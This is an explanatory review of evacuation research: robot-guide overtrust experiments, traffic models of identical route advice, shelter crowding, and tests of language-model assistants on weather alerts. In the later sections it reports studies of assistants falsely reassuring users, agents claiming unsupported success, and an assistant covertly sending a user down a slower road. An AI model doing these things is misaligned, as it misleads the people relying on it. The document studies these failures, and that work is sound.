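- People may have treated the earlier detour as irrelevant to the emergency. But most said they had noticed the mistake, and they followed anyway.
- They may not have felt at risk. Some put the smoke down to the experiment, and others saw and smelled it without feeling in immediate danger.
- Stress may have narrowed their attention to the most obvious route, which was the one the robot pointed to. Many people did not notice the exit sign at all.

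If people never noticed an alternative to following the robot, they didn't choose between the two, and "trust" may be the wrong word. When asked, 81 percent said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterward from what they had done.

The Georgia Tech researchers also suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure." It had an official-sounding name on its side and was provided by the university. Volunteers could reasonably assume that a university wouldn't lead them into a real fire, and participants rated the emergency low for realism. People might be less likely to obey a stranger's robot in a shopping mall.

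### Online, people abandon a robot that fails

Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than the alternative. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) found something similar in online experiments, reported in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. Participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. An efficient robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a poor one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. Self-reported trust fell by 53 percent after poor guidance.

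People's choices depended on what they stood to lose. In one version they earned a bonus for getting out quickly, and in another they were told to imagine an emergency they would survive only by finding the exit in time. A single failure by the robot reduced decisions to follow it by 30 percent in the bonus version and 50 percent in the emergency version. Some people in the bonus version kept using a robot they no longer trusted because they thought it was better than no guide. A resident could follow a chatbot's route for the same reason, so the number of people who follow advice is not a reliable measure of how many believe it.

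The pilot studies for these mazes may be even more relevant to AI advice. The researchers tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes before realizing that it had failed. Others watched a robot bump into a wall repeatedly without understanding that anything was wrong. The team dropped these failures from the main experiments, which therefore measured how people respond to errors they can recognize. Someone following a chatbot's directions toward a flooded road may have no sign of the error until she gets there.

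Trust lost in the online experiments was also easy to win back. The team had the virtual robot apologize for a detour or promise to do better. In one comparison on Wagner's slides, about 23 percent of people trusted the robot when it made the statement early, and about 70 percent did when it made the statement late, as they were deciding how to get out. The statement didn't make the robot more reliable. A language model can apologize fluently whenever a user points out a mistake, so an apology is poor evidence that the next route it suggests is correct.

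### Later experiments with robots

Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, ran a larger physical experiment with 112 people. They set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 percent followed it. The 2016 result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one small sample, although Wagner worked on both experiments. The 2023 result is clearer evidence of compliance than of overtrust, because a distant exit can be the right one.

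*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) reports that participants in the group's earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) had a virtual robot point one way while animated characters went another, and found that people were more likely to follow the robot if it explained its directions. Explanations are therefore useful when the robot is right, but a convincing explanation of a wrong direction can lead people away from a crowd that is heading to safety.

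The lowest figure comes from a different research group. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2021 review by Wagner, describes a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues in which a physical robot influenced only about 12 percent of evacuees to follow it but still shortened the evacuation.

Even correct directions may not get people out in time. Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, gave 20 people three minutes to leave a smoke-filled virtual school with a robot that could direct them to the exit. Participants could earn money by collecting items on the way, but they lost it all if they were still inside when time ran out. Only two got out in the first round, and 17 did in the second. The early failures may simply show that people underestimate how long leaving takes until they have tried it. They don't show distrust of the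 robot, because the money gave participants a reason to linger and the building was hard to navigate.

| Experiment | The robot's guidance | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech corridor, 26 people | Pointed to a back exit, after a good or poor start | All followed |
| Georgia Tech exploratory versions, 16 people | Broke down, was immobilized or pointed to a dark room | 14 followed or stood by it |
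| Online emergency maze | Failed in the first round | Decision to follow fell by 50% |
| Physical follow-up, 112 people | Led to a distant, less familiar exit | About 95% followed |
| Boukas and colleagues, simulated evacuation | Guided evacuees out | About 12% followed |
| Virtual school, 20 people | Showed the correct way out | 2 got out in time at first, then 17 |

### Why the corridor and the screen disagree

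One online experiment used almost the same scenario as the corridor experiment. A virtual robot took a roundabout route to a meeting room, the participant filled out a survey, and an emergency began. Wagner and colleagues report a large drop in the number who followed the robot after the detour, but there was no drop in the physical corridor.

Time pressure can't be the only reason people follow a robot's directions. The online emergency mazes had a countdown on the screen, and people still abandoned the robot. People also do what robots ask when they are in no hurry. In a study by Booth and colleagues, a robot outside a locked dormitory asked students to let it in. Groups did so about 70 percent of the time, and individuals about 80 percent of the time when the robot posed as a food delivery. Fifteen people thought it might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They may have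 done so out of politeness rather than trust.

Whether people notice that they have a choice seems to matter more. Online, participants had to say whether they wanted the robot's help, which made them think about the alternative. In the corridor, nobody asked them, the robot was bright and directly ahead, and the exit sign was easy to miss. This explanation is an inference from comparing the designs, since no experiment in the series changed only this feature.

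*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which a robot leads participants on a tour of university buildings. The robot tells them that they may leave by any exit and has them choose one themselves. Later it makes two obvious navigation errors. Then a fire or a gunman appears, and the robot leads them away from clearly marked exits. Eye tracking shows whether participants looked at the signs, which should help to distinguish people who overlooked the exit from people who saw it and followed the robot anyway. The researchers expected most people to follow the robot, but they had only just begun the experiment and reported no results.

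People may also follow a robot's directions because it seems to have authority, and a physical robot could seem to have more authority than one on a screen. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video.

### From a robot to a chatbot

None of these people got their directions from a language model, and the participants in the chatbot experiments described earlier were in no danger. Predicting what a resident will do after asking a chatbot for a route as the water rises requires combining the two kinds of evidence, which support different predictions.

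A chatbot has no body or flashing lights, and it isn't part of the building's safety equipment. If those features made people follow the robot, they should be less likely to follow a chatbot. But a chatbot can explain its advice, and explanations made people more likely to follow a robot against a crowd. The resident has also chosen to ask the chatbot, and may see no alternative on her screen. The chatbot's earlier mistakes may not make her trust it less, because she would first have to find out about them.

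To separate these influences, researchers could give participants a map, a deadline and a chatbot that recommends either an open road or a closed one. They could vary the deadline and show the closure on only half of the maps. Taking the closed road even when the map showed the closure would be much stronger evidence of overtrust than a high credibility rating. If people took it only when the map left the closure out, the remedy would be to put official road information next to the chatbot's answer. A group with no chatbot would show how many people choose the closed road on their own. The Georgia Tech experiment could not show this for its back exit.

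### What a staged fire can show about a real one

The corridor experiment shows that people can follow a machine that has just failed in front of them, but it can't be used to estimate what share of a building's occupants would do so. Wagner's review says that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies, and argues for experiments with real robots operating as they would in an emergency. But ethics boards rightly won't allow researchers to put volunteers in real danger, and if volunteers don't believe an alarm, the data are doubtful.

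It is unclear whether these experiments overestimate or underestimate how readily people would follow a machine in a real emergency. Real fear might narrow people's attention further and make them follow more readily. It might also make them look harder for another way out, as the online participants seemed to do when they imagined an emergency instead of a bonus. Most volunteers in the Georgia Tech corridor also faced the robot without a crowd, a family to collect or a colleague to consult, so they had little chance for the milling that might reveal an error.

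Computer simulations have the same problem if they are based on the same staged events. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) used video of 14 people following a robot to build models that predict where an evacuee will move next. The models can help engineers design a robot's movements, but if those 14 people followed calmly because they suspected a drill, the simulated evacuees will also follow calmly.

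Unannounced drills in ordinary workplaces would come closer to a real emergency, especially if some floors had a robot and others only the usual signs. The usual methods need testing too. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public address announcements told evacuees to return to their desks. A robot or chatbot that sometimes gives wrong directions could still improve on a building's existing system, but only comparing the two would show whether it does.

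## Traffic models of many people following the same advice

The robots in these experiments mostly guided one person or a small group. A navigation app or chatbot can guide thousands of drivers at once, which can cause convergence, where too many drivers take the same road. Researchers cannot evacuate a city twice to compare two kinds of advice, so most of the evidence on convergence comes from mathematical models and computer simulations.

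### Copying other people and receiving the same advice

People use the word "herding" both for copying, as when a family sees its neighbors drive off and follows them, and for shared advice, where people who never see each other get the same answer from the same source.

When people copy their neighbors, the behavior spreads from household to household, and a driver following a neighbor can at least see the line of cars ahead. But when many people receive the same advice, it can bring strangers from opposite sides of town to the same junction within minutes.

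Traffic engineers were studying shared advice decades before large language models could give directions. In *Dynamic network models and driver information systems*, Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi (1991) modeled how drivers take in new information and use it to choose a route. They warned that better information could have "counter-productive effects" as well as benefits, and left the size of those effects to later research. Kaysi's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information* (1992), describes two such effects that matter in an evacuation.

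- **Concentration.** Drivers normally spread out, partly because they have different and often mistaken ideas about which road is fastest. Accurate information removes those differences, so drivers with similar preferences pick the same road at the same time. This can happen even when everyone is rational and the information is correct.
- **Overreaction.** So many drivers respond to a traffic report that the congestion moves to another road, and it may then swing back. The cause is that neither the drivers nor the system predicted how everyone else would use the report.

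Kaysi's examples of overreaction include a French radio service that advised people on the best day and route for their holiday trips. Kaysi also cites models by Arnott and colleagues in which, under some conditions, the average cost of a trip was higher when drivers had perfect information than when they had none. De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) therefore questioned whether route guidance always reduces congestion.

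### Two roads out of town

In this invented example, 4,000 cars must leave a town and all of them are ready at once. Road A carries 1,200 cars an hour, and the drive takes 20 minutes. Road B carries 1,000 an hour, and the drive takes 35 minutes. The time to clear each road is the number of cars divided by the hourly capacity, plus the drive time. If everyone takes Road A, clearing it takes 4,000/1,200 hours plus 20 minutes, or 3 hours 40 minutes.

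In the best split, the last cars on both roads arrive at the same time. If *x* cars take A, then *x*/1,200 + 20/60 must equal (4,000 − *x*)/1,000 + 35/60, so *x* is about 2,320.

| How the drivers divide | Cars on A | Cars on B | Last car arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes A | 4,000 | 0 | 3 h 40 min |
| Best split | 2,320 | 1,680 | 2 h 16 min |
| Half follow an assistant to A, the rest divide as in the best split | 3,160 | 840 | 2 h 58 min |
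| Half follow an assistant that sends equal numbers to A and B, the rest divide as in the best split | 2,160 | 1,840 | 2 h 25 min |

When half of the drivers follow the assistant to A, the evacuation takes 42 minutes longer than it needs to. Road B clears after about 1 hour 25 minutes and then goes unused while people wait in line for A. A test that scored the assistant's 2,000 answers one at a time could still mark them all correct, because A is the faster road for anyone who asks before the line forms.

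The table assumes that the other drivers don't react to the line on A. If they could see it and enough of them switched to B, the town would still clear in 2 hours 16 minutes, as long as the assistant guided no more than 58 percent of the drivers. Above that share, A would be overloaded whatever the others did. An assistant with a modest number of users may therefore do little harm on a clear afternoon but much more at night or in smoke, when drivers can't see how long the line is.

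### Selfish drivers and Braess's paradox

In selfish routing, each driver takes the fastest route available, given what everyone else does. Traffic reaches a user equilibrium when no driver can shorten their trip by switching routes. The system optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time.

In the two-road town they are the same. Selfish drivers with perfect live information would all take road A until the wait there reached 15 minutes, then split between the roads so that both took equally long. The town would clear in 2 hours 16 minutes. The extra delay in the example comes from identical advice, not from selfishness.

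On other networks, selfishness does cause delay. Braess's paradox is the finding that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. In a textbook case, 4,000 drivers have two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. Half the drivers take each route, and every trip lasts 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes no time opens between the two narrow roads. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes on a wide road. Every driver therefore takes both narrow roads, and every trip lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

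An app that shows all its users a little-known cut-through has much the same effect as opening a new road. But the paradox may seldom matter much. *User Equilibrium Route Assignment for Microscopic Pedestrian Simulation* (2014) notes that the user equilibrium and the system optimum often differ little in realistic road networks. Equilibrium also describes evacuations poorly, since evacuees don't know the traffic conditions perfectly, as *Evacuation Route Planning for Alternative Fuel Vehicles* (2021) points out. Missing and outdated information seems to be a bigger problem than the paradox.

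### How old data makes the advice swing

Suppose cars leave the same town at a steady 2,000 an hour, less than the 2,200 the two roads can carry together. Every driver follows an assistant that recommends whichever road was faster 30 minutes ago.

At first everyone takes A. After about 22 minutes, the line there makes A as slow as B, but the assistant's data won't show this for another half hour. By then a trip on A takes 55 minutes. The assistant now sends everyone to B, and its data lag again. When it switches back 40 minutes later, a trip on B takes 75 minutes, and the line on A has been gone for five minutes. With live data, no trip would take longer than 35 minutes.

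In this example, each road carries its full capacity however long the line is. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) uses a more realistic model in which a crowded road lets fewer cars through. When the delay in the data was short, the swings in traffic between two identical roads died out. Past a critical delay, they grew until both roads jammed, even though the roads could have carried all the traffic. The team also tested the idea in a simulated grid of streets.

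Krall and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. One is to give travel times to fewer drivers. The other is to average those times over a longer period, so that a brief peak doesn't send everyone elsewhere. Averaging helps only when the data are already old. With nearly live data, it adds delay and makes congestion more likely. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) also found that general use of routing apps can make traffic swing between highways, and proposed controlling how quickly drivers react to congestion.

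These remedies suit everyday congestion better than disasters. An app can reasonably average reports of slow roads, but it should immediately pass on a report of a burning or flooded road to everyone. Averaging the two kinds of report together could send drivers into danger.

Kaysi proposed a more demanding solution, basing advice on a traffic forecast that includes drivers' response to the advice. Few chatbots could make such a forecast by themselves. An assistant with no traffic data keeps recommending road A until someone updates it.

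### Simulations on real road networks

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) tested whether navigation services concentrate traffic, using routes from real services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. They simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome and raised the share of drivers who followed a service from zero to 100 percent. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge.

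At low adoption, drivers used slightly more of the road network than before. Once adoption passed about 25 to 50 percent, they used less of it. At full adoption, the number of road segments in use had fallen by 12 to 14 percent in Florence, 4 to 7 percent in Milan and 10 to 14 percent in Rome. Traffic moved toward highways and main roads.

This wasn't always harmful. The study measured carbon dioxide emissions, which rise with congestion, and in Milan some services cut them by about a fifth even at full adoption. In Rome, where the services favored roads that were already busy, four of them raised emissions above the level with no guidance. Spare capacity on the recommended roads seems to make the difference, and a mass evacuation is likely to use it up quickly. The services also based their routes on typical traffic for the time of day, which would be a poor guide to traffic during a fire.

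Guidance has had more encouraging results in evacuation simulations. *Developing Transportation Response Strategies for Wildfire Evacuations* (Zhao and Wong, 2021) modeled a fire in the hills of Berkeley, California, basing drivers' behavior on surveys of 466 people who had evacuated from real wildfires. Limiting households to one vehicle and having more drivers (half, for example) reroute by GPS cut the number of vehicles caught in the fire's path by over 50 percent and evacuation time by about 30 percent.

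These results are consistent with the two-road example, because drivers in Berkeley rerouted in response to current traffic, which spreads cars out, whereas the invented assistant gave everyone one fixed answer. But Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) showed mathematically, in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, that using live routing apps can also leave part of the traffic unable to get through, so that congestion builds up where trips begin, which in an evacuation is the area people are trying to leave.

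Phased evacuation, in which officials release one zone at a time, reduced the number of exposed vehicles in Berkeley even more. With a suitable interval between zones, it cut that number by over 90 percent, though the whole evacuation took slightly longer. In the two-road town, for example, if officials release cars only as fast as the roads can take them, the last car still arrives after 2 hours 16 minutes, but its driver waits at home instead of in traffic. Releasing cars more slowly than that makes the evacuation longer.

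Whether home is the better place to wait depends on the fire. Soga, Comfort and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Wildfire Evacuation Strategies and Coordination Plans*, simulated evacuations in four areas of Marin County, California. Staggering departures at suitable intervals cut average travel time by 13.5 to 70 percent, but in some situations it exposed more vehicles to the fire. The right interval depends on how fast the fire spreads and how many people are leaving.

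### When only some drivers comply

*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a planner who recommends routes but can't make anyone take them. The simulation uses highways in eastern Massachusetts, with four groups of 1,053 travelers waiting at the start and a three-hour limit. Each traveler takes either the recommended route or their usual one. Travelers are less likely to comply when the recommended route looks slower or more congested, and more likely to comply when they know the route or when recent advice has worked out well. Bad advice early on therefore makes travelers less likely to comply later.

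All four habitual routes cross the same stretch of road, where an incident can cut capacity by 80 percent. The table shows the average total hours spent by all travelers under several policies.

| Routes recommended | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Habitual routes only, the same as no guidance | 27,020 |
| Equal shares on each of three routes | 7,981 |
| A fixed plan that allows for congestion | 3,542 |
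| A plan that looks ahead and updates every 15 minutes | 3,318 |

These figures include a penalty of 5 hours for each traveler still on the road after three hours and 20 hours for each one still waiting to leave, so they are not evacuation times.

Guo and colleagues emphasize looking ahead, and their best policy beats the alternatives, but the simplest measures bring most of the benefit. Equal shares achieve about 80 percent of the improvement between the top and bottom rows, and the fixed plan achieves about 99 percent. Equal shares are riskier, though. In the worst 1 percent of scenarios, they take more than 15,800 hours, compared with about 3,850 for the fixed plan.

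The best policy recommended the habitual routes 9 percent of the time. Another policy recommended them to almost nobody and lost only about 3,500 hours, so planners in this network could stop recommending the habitual routes with little loss of time.

### Assumptions that drive the results

Guo and colleagues chose a road network well suited to route guidance. Every habitual route shares one weak point, and the best detour is only about half a percent longer. Many mountain towns have only one road out, so advice about routes can't help there, although advice about when to leave still can. Guo and colleagues also set the compliance rates themselves instead of measuring them among evacuees, and assumed travelers always accept the destination they are given.

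Departure times are another weak point, because a phased plan works only if people leave roughly when their zone's turn comes. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) used household surveys to model evacuees' choices. The models predicted means of transport well but timing less accurately, because timing depends on events that surveys don't record. Phones may provide better data on timing. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) estimates departures in the 2025 Palisades and Eaton fires by comparing the number of people in each small map square with the usual number, and measures delay from when the evacuation order reached the square. These estimates could replace the assumed departure times in the simulations, though counts of people per square don't show which road they took.

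None of these simulations includes an AI assistant. To add one, researchers would need to know how many residents would ask it for a route, how similar its answers would be and how many people would follow them. They could measure the similarity now by asking an assistant for a way out from several hundred addresses in one town and counting how many of the routes use each road.

### The same problem at shelters

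Shelters can fill up, just as roads can. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents BEACON, a phone app with a chatbot based on a language model. For each user, the app finds the shortest route to a shelter that avoids fires, evacuation areas and reported hazards. This improves on navigation services that route people through areas they asked to avoid. But the routing method doesn't account for how many other users BEACON has sent the same way, and the team leaves live data on shelter availability for future work. Users who live on the same street will therefore tend to be sent along the same road to the same shelter.

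MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CrisisChat* describes a prototype chatbot designed around this problem. The system uses flood predictions and demographic data to estimate where people will go, including people who never use the chatbot. It directs each user to a shelter by weighing distance against predicted crowding across all the shelters. The laboratory gives no test results and is looking for funding to develop the chatbot further. George Mason University's *AI to guide panicky public during disasters* (2025) describes PCExplorer, a project that aims to guide people to shelters and help officials estimate demand.

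An invented example shows what such a system can achieve when only some people use it. Of 600 evacuees, 450 live nearest to the north shelter, which has 300 places, and 150 live nearest to the south shelter, which has 500. If everyone goes to the nearest shelter, the north shelter turns 150 people away. Now suppose one in five evacuees in each part of town uses the chatbot, and it sends all of them to the south shelter. The north shelter then gets 360 people and turns away 60 instead of 150.

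To do this, the chatbot needs a good estimate of what the other 480 people will do. It also has to ask 90 people who live near the north shelter to drive farther, so that people who never consulted it can have the places there.

### Ways to spread people out

The simplest remedy is for an assistant to vary its recommendations. In the two-road town, an assistant that randomly sent half its users down each road would cut the clearing time from 2 hours 58 minutes to 2 hours 25 minutes. It wouldn't need data on either road's capacity, only confirmation that both were safe and had room.

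Assigning each driver a road by coin toss can confuse people. During Hurricane Katrina, diverging evacuation routes left drivers confused and hesitant at intersections, which led to major detours and delays, according to *Evacuation Route Planning for Alternative Fuel Vehicles*. Assigning the same road to everyone in a neighborhood may work better. People who copy their neighbors would then be following the plan, and those who check a neighbor's route would find that it matches their own.

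An assistant can support a phased evacuation only if it knows the user's zone and whether officials have released it yet. General advice to "leave early to beat the traffic" undermines a phased plan because it encourages people in later zones to take road space needed by people in the most endangered zone. Something similar happened on a huge scale before Hurricane Rita, though AI was not involved. Even under a phased plan, an assistant shouldn't tell people to wait when fire is approaching their street faster than planners expected.

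Competition between assistants won't spread drivers out by itself. Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes from different navigation services overlapped by 76 percent on average, and that a mix of services produced much the same concentration as a single one. Providers can also overcorrect. If two providers see that A has 400 too many cars and each diverts 400 drivers to B, together they move twice as many as they should. To avoid this, they need a common plan or a way to share what they have already recommended. Zhao and Wong advise public agencies to build partnerships with GPS-routing services, and the same advice could apply to companies that run chatbots.

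### Who gets the slower road

Spreading people across routes means giving some of them a slower route so that others can escape. *User Equilibrium Route Assignment for Microscopic Pedestrian Simulation* discusses whether it is acceptable for planners to do this in an emergency.

Drivers sent to the slower road may lose little time. If the two-road town uses the best split instead of sending everyone down A, and drivers leave in the same order, the average driver arrives 39 minutes sooner. Most of the 1,680 drivers on B also arrive sooner, because A would have been full. About 250 of them arrive later than they would have if everyone had taken A, but none by more than 15 minutes.

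Planners can also limit the sacrifice. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) reviews methods that minimize total travel time while limiting how much any one driver may lose. In one evacuation method, nobody's evacuation may take longer than a set multiple of the fastest person's. For a wildfire, a limit on danger would make more sense than a limit on minutes, since a ten-minute detour away from the flames is safer than one along their edge. Planners could also reserve the short road for those who need it most, such as a bus carrying nursing home residents on oxygen.

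The question of honesty is harder to settle. A resident who asks for the fastest way out will assume the answer is the fastest for her. If the assistant sends her to B for the good of the town without telling her, it has misled her, and once she finds out, she may ignore its next warning. If it tells her, she may take A anyway. *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks* (2024) notes that the system optimum is hard to reach if users don't comply.

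The assistant could tell her, "Both roads are safe. A is shorter, but we are sending your neighborhood by B so that neither road jams." This is true and gives her a reason to comply. Researchers could test whether the explanation helps by giving some participants the reason and others only the route, then comparing how many in each group take B.

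## Tests of language models on disaster questions

Tests of language models examine the advice itself, whereas the traffic models take the advice as given and calculate what happens when many people follow it. The test closest to the river-town case is Fadurudeen's replay of real weather alerts, which measured how often an assistant implies that all is well while an alert is in force.

### Replaying real weather alerts

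Fadurudeen built Stormwise, open-source software that lets a voice assistant advise people on preparing for severe weather. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, Fadurudeen compared the full system with a version that had data only on the season and the current weather. The limited version reported no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

To find out how common such errors are, Fadurudeen recorded official alerts and weather conditions for 61 US cities and six cities abroad over four days in October 2026. The records provided 117 cases: 69 with an active alert, 32 quiet US controls and 16 in places the Weather Service doesn't cover. Each case is a saved snapshot, so different versions of the assistant can be tested on the same situation.

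The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had five versions. They differed in whether the assistant received the alerts and in its prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Four of the versions had to fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme," the steps to take and the reasoning.

| What the assistant received | False reassurance in alert cases | Any alarm on quiet controls | "Moderate" or higher on quiet controls |
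|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and Stormwise's own prompt | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and a neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Neutral prompt, no alerts | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Neutral prompt, no alerts, told to disclose this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Only a question about how to prepare in a named place | Gave no guidance | Not scored | Not scored |

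Fadurudeen judged false reassurance by reading the answers but took the alarm figures from the severity given on the form. An answer can describe calm conditions in its text and still report a "minor" severity on the form.

With the neutral prompt, adding the alerts removed all 26 cases of false reassurance. Nothing else changed, so missing data caused the error. Finding zero cases in 66 or 69 answers does not rule out false reassurance, though. If the true rate were 5 percent, about 3 in 100 sets of 66 answers would still contain none.

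The assistant without alerts also discussed the wrong hazard in 19 of the 69 cases and downplayed the alert in 7. It dealt with the right hazard properly in only 17, presumably because the current weather indicated what the hazard was. When it received only a plain question, it always asked what the user was preparing for, which did not reassure the user but did not help either.

### Alarms on quiet days

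Even with the alerts, the assistant's answers were often wrong on quiet days. With the neutral prompt, it raised some alarm on 87.5 percent of the controls, but 27 of those 28 answers rated the severity "minor." Someone who asks how to prepare may expect to hear about something to prepare for, even on an ordinary day. The assistant chose "moderate" or higher for only 3.1 percent of the controls. Without alerts, it chose "moderate" for nearly half of them.

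Stormwise's own prompt tells the model that if there are no alerts, it should say so briefly and "not invent urgency." Adding this sentence to the neutral prompt cut the alarm rate from 87.5 to 31.3 percent. Removing it from Stormwise's full prompt increased the number of controls with an alarm only from none to one. Something else in the full prompt evidently also prevents alarms, but Fadurudeen hasn't identified it. Developers can't assume that the sentence will work equally well in another product.

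### How much weight the replay can bear

Fadurudeen built the system, ran the test and labeled every answer, with no second rater. Six of Stormwise's 66 answers were first labeled as false reassurance. Fadurudeen then wrote a seven-category scheme that treats downplaying an alert as a separate error, and the count fell to zero.

If downplaying also counts as false reassurance, the published counts are 3 cases in 66 for Stormwise, 1 in 69 for the neutral prompt with alerts, and 33 and 34 in 69 for the two versions without alerts. Alert data helps under either definition, but Stormwise has a perfect score only when downplaying is excluded.

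The sample has no tornado or hurricane cases, and no alert had the highest official severity. The recording computer was in sleep mode for 77 percent of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. Coastal and air-quality alerts make up almost half of the 69 cases. These hazards can be hard to see in a report of current weather, so the false reassurance rate might be lower during a violent storm. The study also did not score the quality of the advice, so an answer that mentioned the flood warning could count as correct even if it recommended a flooded road.

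Automated scoring would have led to the wrong conclusion. Fadurudeen first searched the answers for telltale phrases, but this search found only 4 of the 57 cases of false reassurance that a reader found in the two versions without alerts. In the search results, false reassurance also fell from 21.7 to 5.8 percent when the assistant was told to disclose its lack of alerts, but the hand labels show no reduction.

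### Telling an assistant to admit what it can't see

With the disclosure instruction, 12 answers said that the assistant couldn't see alerts, compared with none before. But 31 described calm conditions or no immediate threat, up from 26. That increase could easily be chance, since 14 cases got worse and 9 got better.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, had much more success with a similar instruction. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool has already failed, such as a request to summarize an attachment that isn't there. Six models produced 3,600 answers, and people checked whether each one claimed a success that the model had no evidence for. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8 percent did. An instruction to disclose the limitation and make no unsupported claims cut this to 9.3 percent. A fixed format, with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action,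 cut it to 0.8 percent.

Fadurudeen points out that the models in that study could see an error, whereas an assistant without access to alerts never receives them. This difference explains why the neutral prompt failed, but it explains the disclosure version's result less well, because that version told the model it couldn't see live alerts.

The designs suggest two other explanations, though no experiment has tested either. One is that the assistant did have data on the current weather. "Conditions are calm" may accurately describe the sky at nine in the evening and still mislead someone living by a river that will flood at midnight. Under Zhu and colleagues' rules, a statement supported by the available data might not count as an error.

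The form may also have pushed the assistant to guess, because it required a severity and had no option for "unknown." In the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, 85 percent of answers to scenarios that forced a choice contained false claims of success with the ordinary prompt, compared with almost none for neutral scenarios.

Fadurudeen recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked." Stormwise already does this for places outside Weather Service coverage. The assistant in the river town could have told the resident, "I couldn't check official alerts, so I don't know whether a flood warning is in force." An "alerts not checked" option on the form might work better than asking for a disclosure in the text, because the assistant would no longer have to disclose its ignorance and rate the danger in the same answer.

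Testing this would be cheap, since the model calls for the main replay cost $4.73. The test should include quiet days with a working alert feed. Zhu and colleagues used only failed tools, so their study can't show how often a strict format makes a model withhold a good answer.

### Wrong and outdated data

An assistant connected to an alert feed can still receive bad data. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke the tools that six models were using for tasks such as booking travel. When a tool returned an error message, the models treated it as a problem 91.3 percent of the time. When it returned something plausible but wrong, such as a list with one item missing, they treated it as a problem 58.8 percent of the time. The second figure overstates how well they detected these errors, because they also reported problems in 26.8 percent of runs where nothing was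 wrong. Asking the models to check each result didn't help.

These tasks did not involve weather, but an alert list can fail in the same way. A list that loses its flash flood warning but keeps a wind advisory still looks complete.

Alerts can also be tests that describe hazards that aren't happening. The Weather Service sometimes broadcasts nationwide tests, and Fadurudeen's first set of cases included ten tsunami warnings that all turned out to be tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because the model recognized one of them. The study now excludes tests, but the Stormwise software it examined does not check the field that marks an alert as "Actual" or "Test," so the software could present a test to a user as a real tsunami warning. *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025), which collected archived US alerts to train models, also found that most of the earthquake alerts were tests.

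Outdated data are harder to catch because every item was true when the software fetched it. The replay couldn't measure this error because each snapshot was current for the moment it represented. Suppose an assistant fetches alerts once an hour, a warning comes out at a random time, and a resident asks a question at a random time within the next hour. The answer has a 50 percent chance of omitting the warning. If the assistant fetches alerts every ten minutes, the chance falls to about 8 percent. Researchers could test how models handle outdated data by giving them four o'clock alerts with a five o'clock question, once with the data's timestamp and once without.

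### Tests of stronger models

Researchers have tested several models stronger than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on disaster questions, but no published study appears to have run them through the same replay.

*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 3,000 questions drawn from disaster documents. On the 2,000 multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 93.1 percent from memory and 99.7 percent when it received the passage containing the answer. Its score fell to 96.7 percent when that passage was mixed with four distracting ones. The distracting passages raised its wrong answers from about 7 to 66, still fewer than the 137 or so it gave from memory. An assistant faces similar distractions when its search returns last year's evacuation order next to today's.

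Multiple-choice questions also don't show what a model would omit from a written answer. When GPT-5.2 wrote its own answers using the right passage, it included 94.6 percent of the key facts that experts had listed. This score does not distinguish between a missing casualty figure and a missing evacuation zone boundary.

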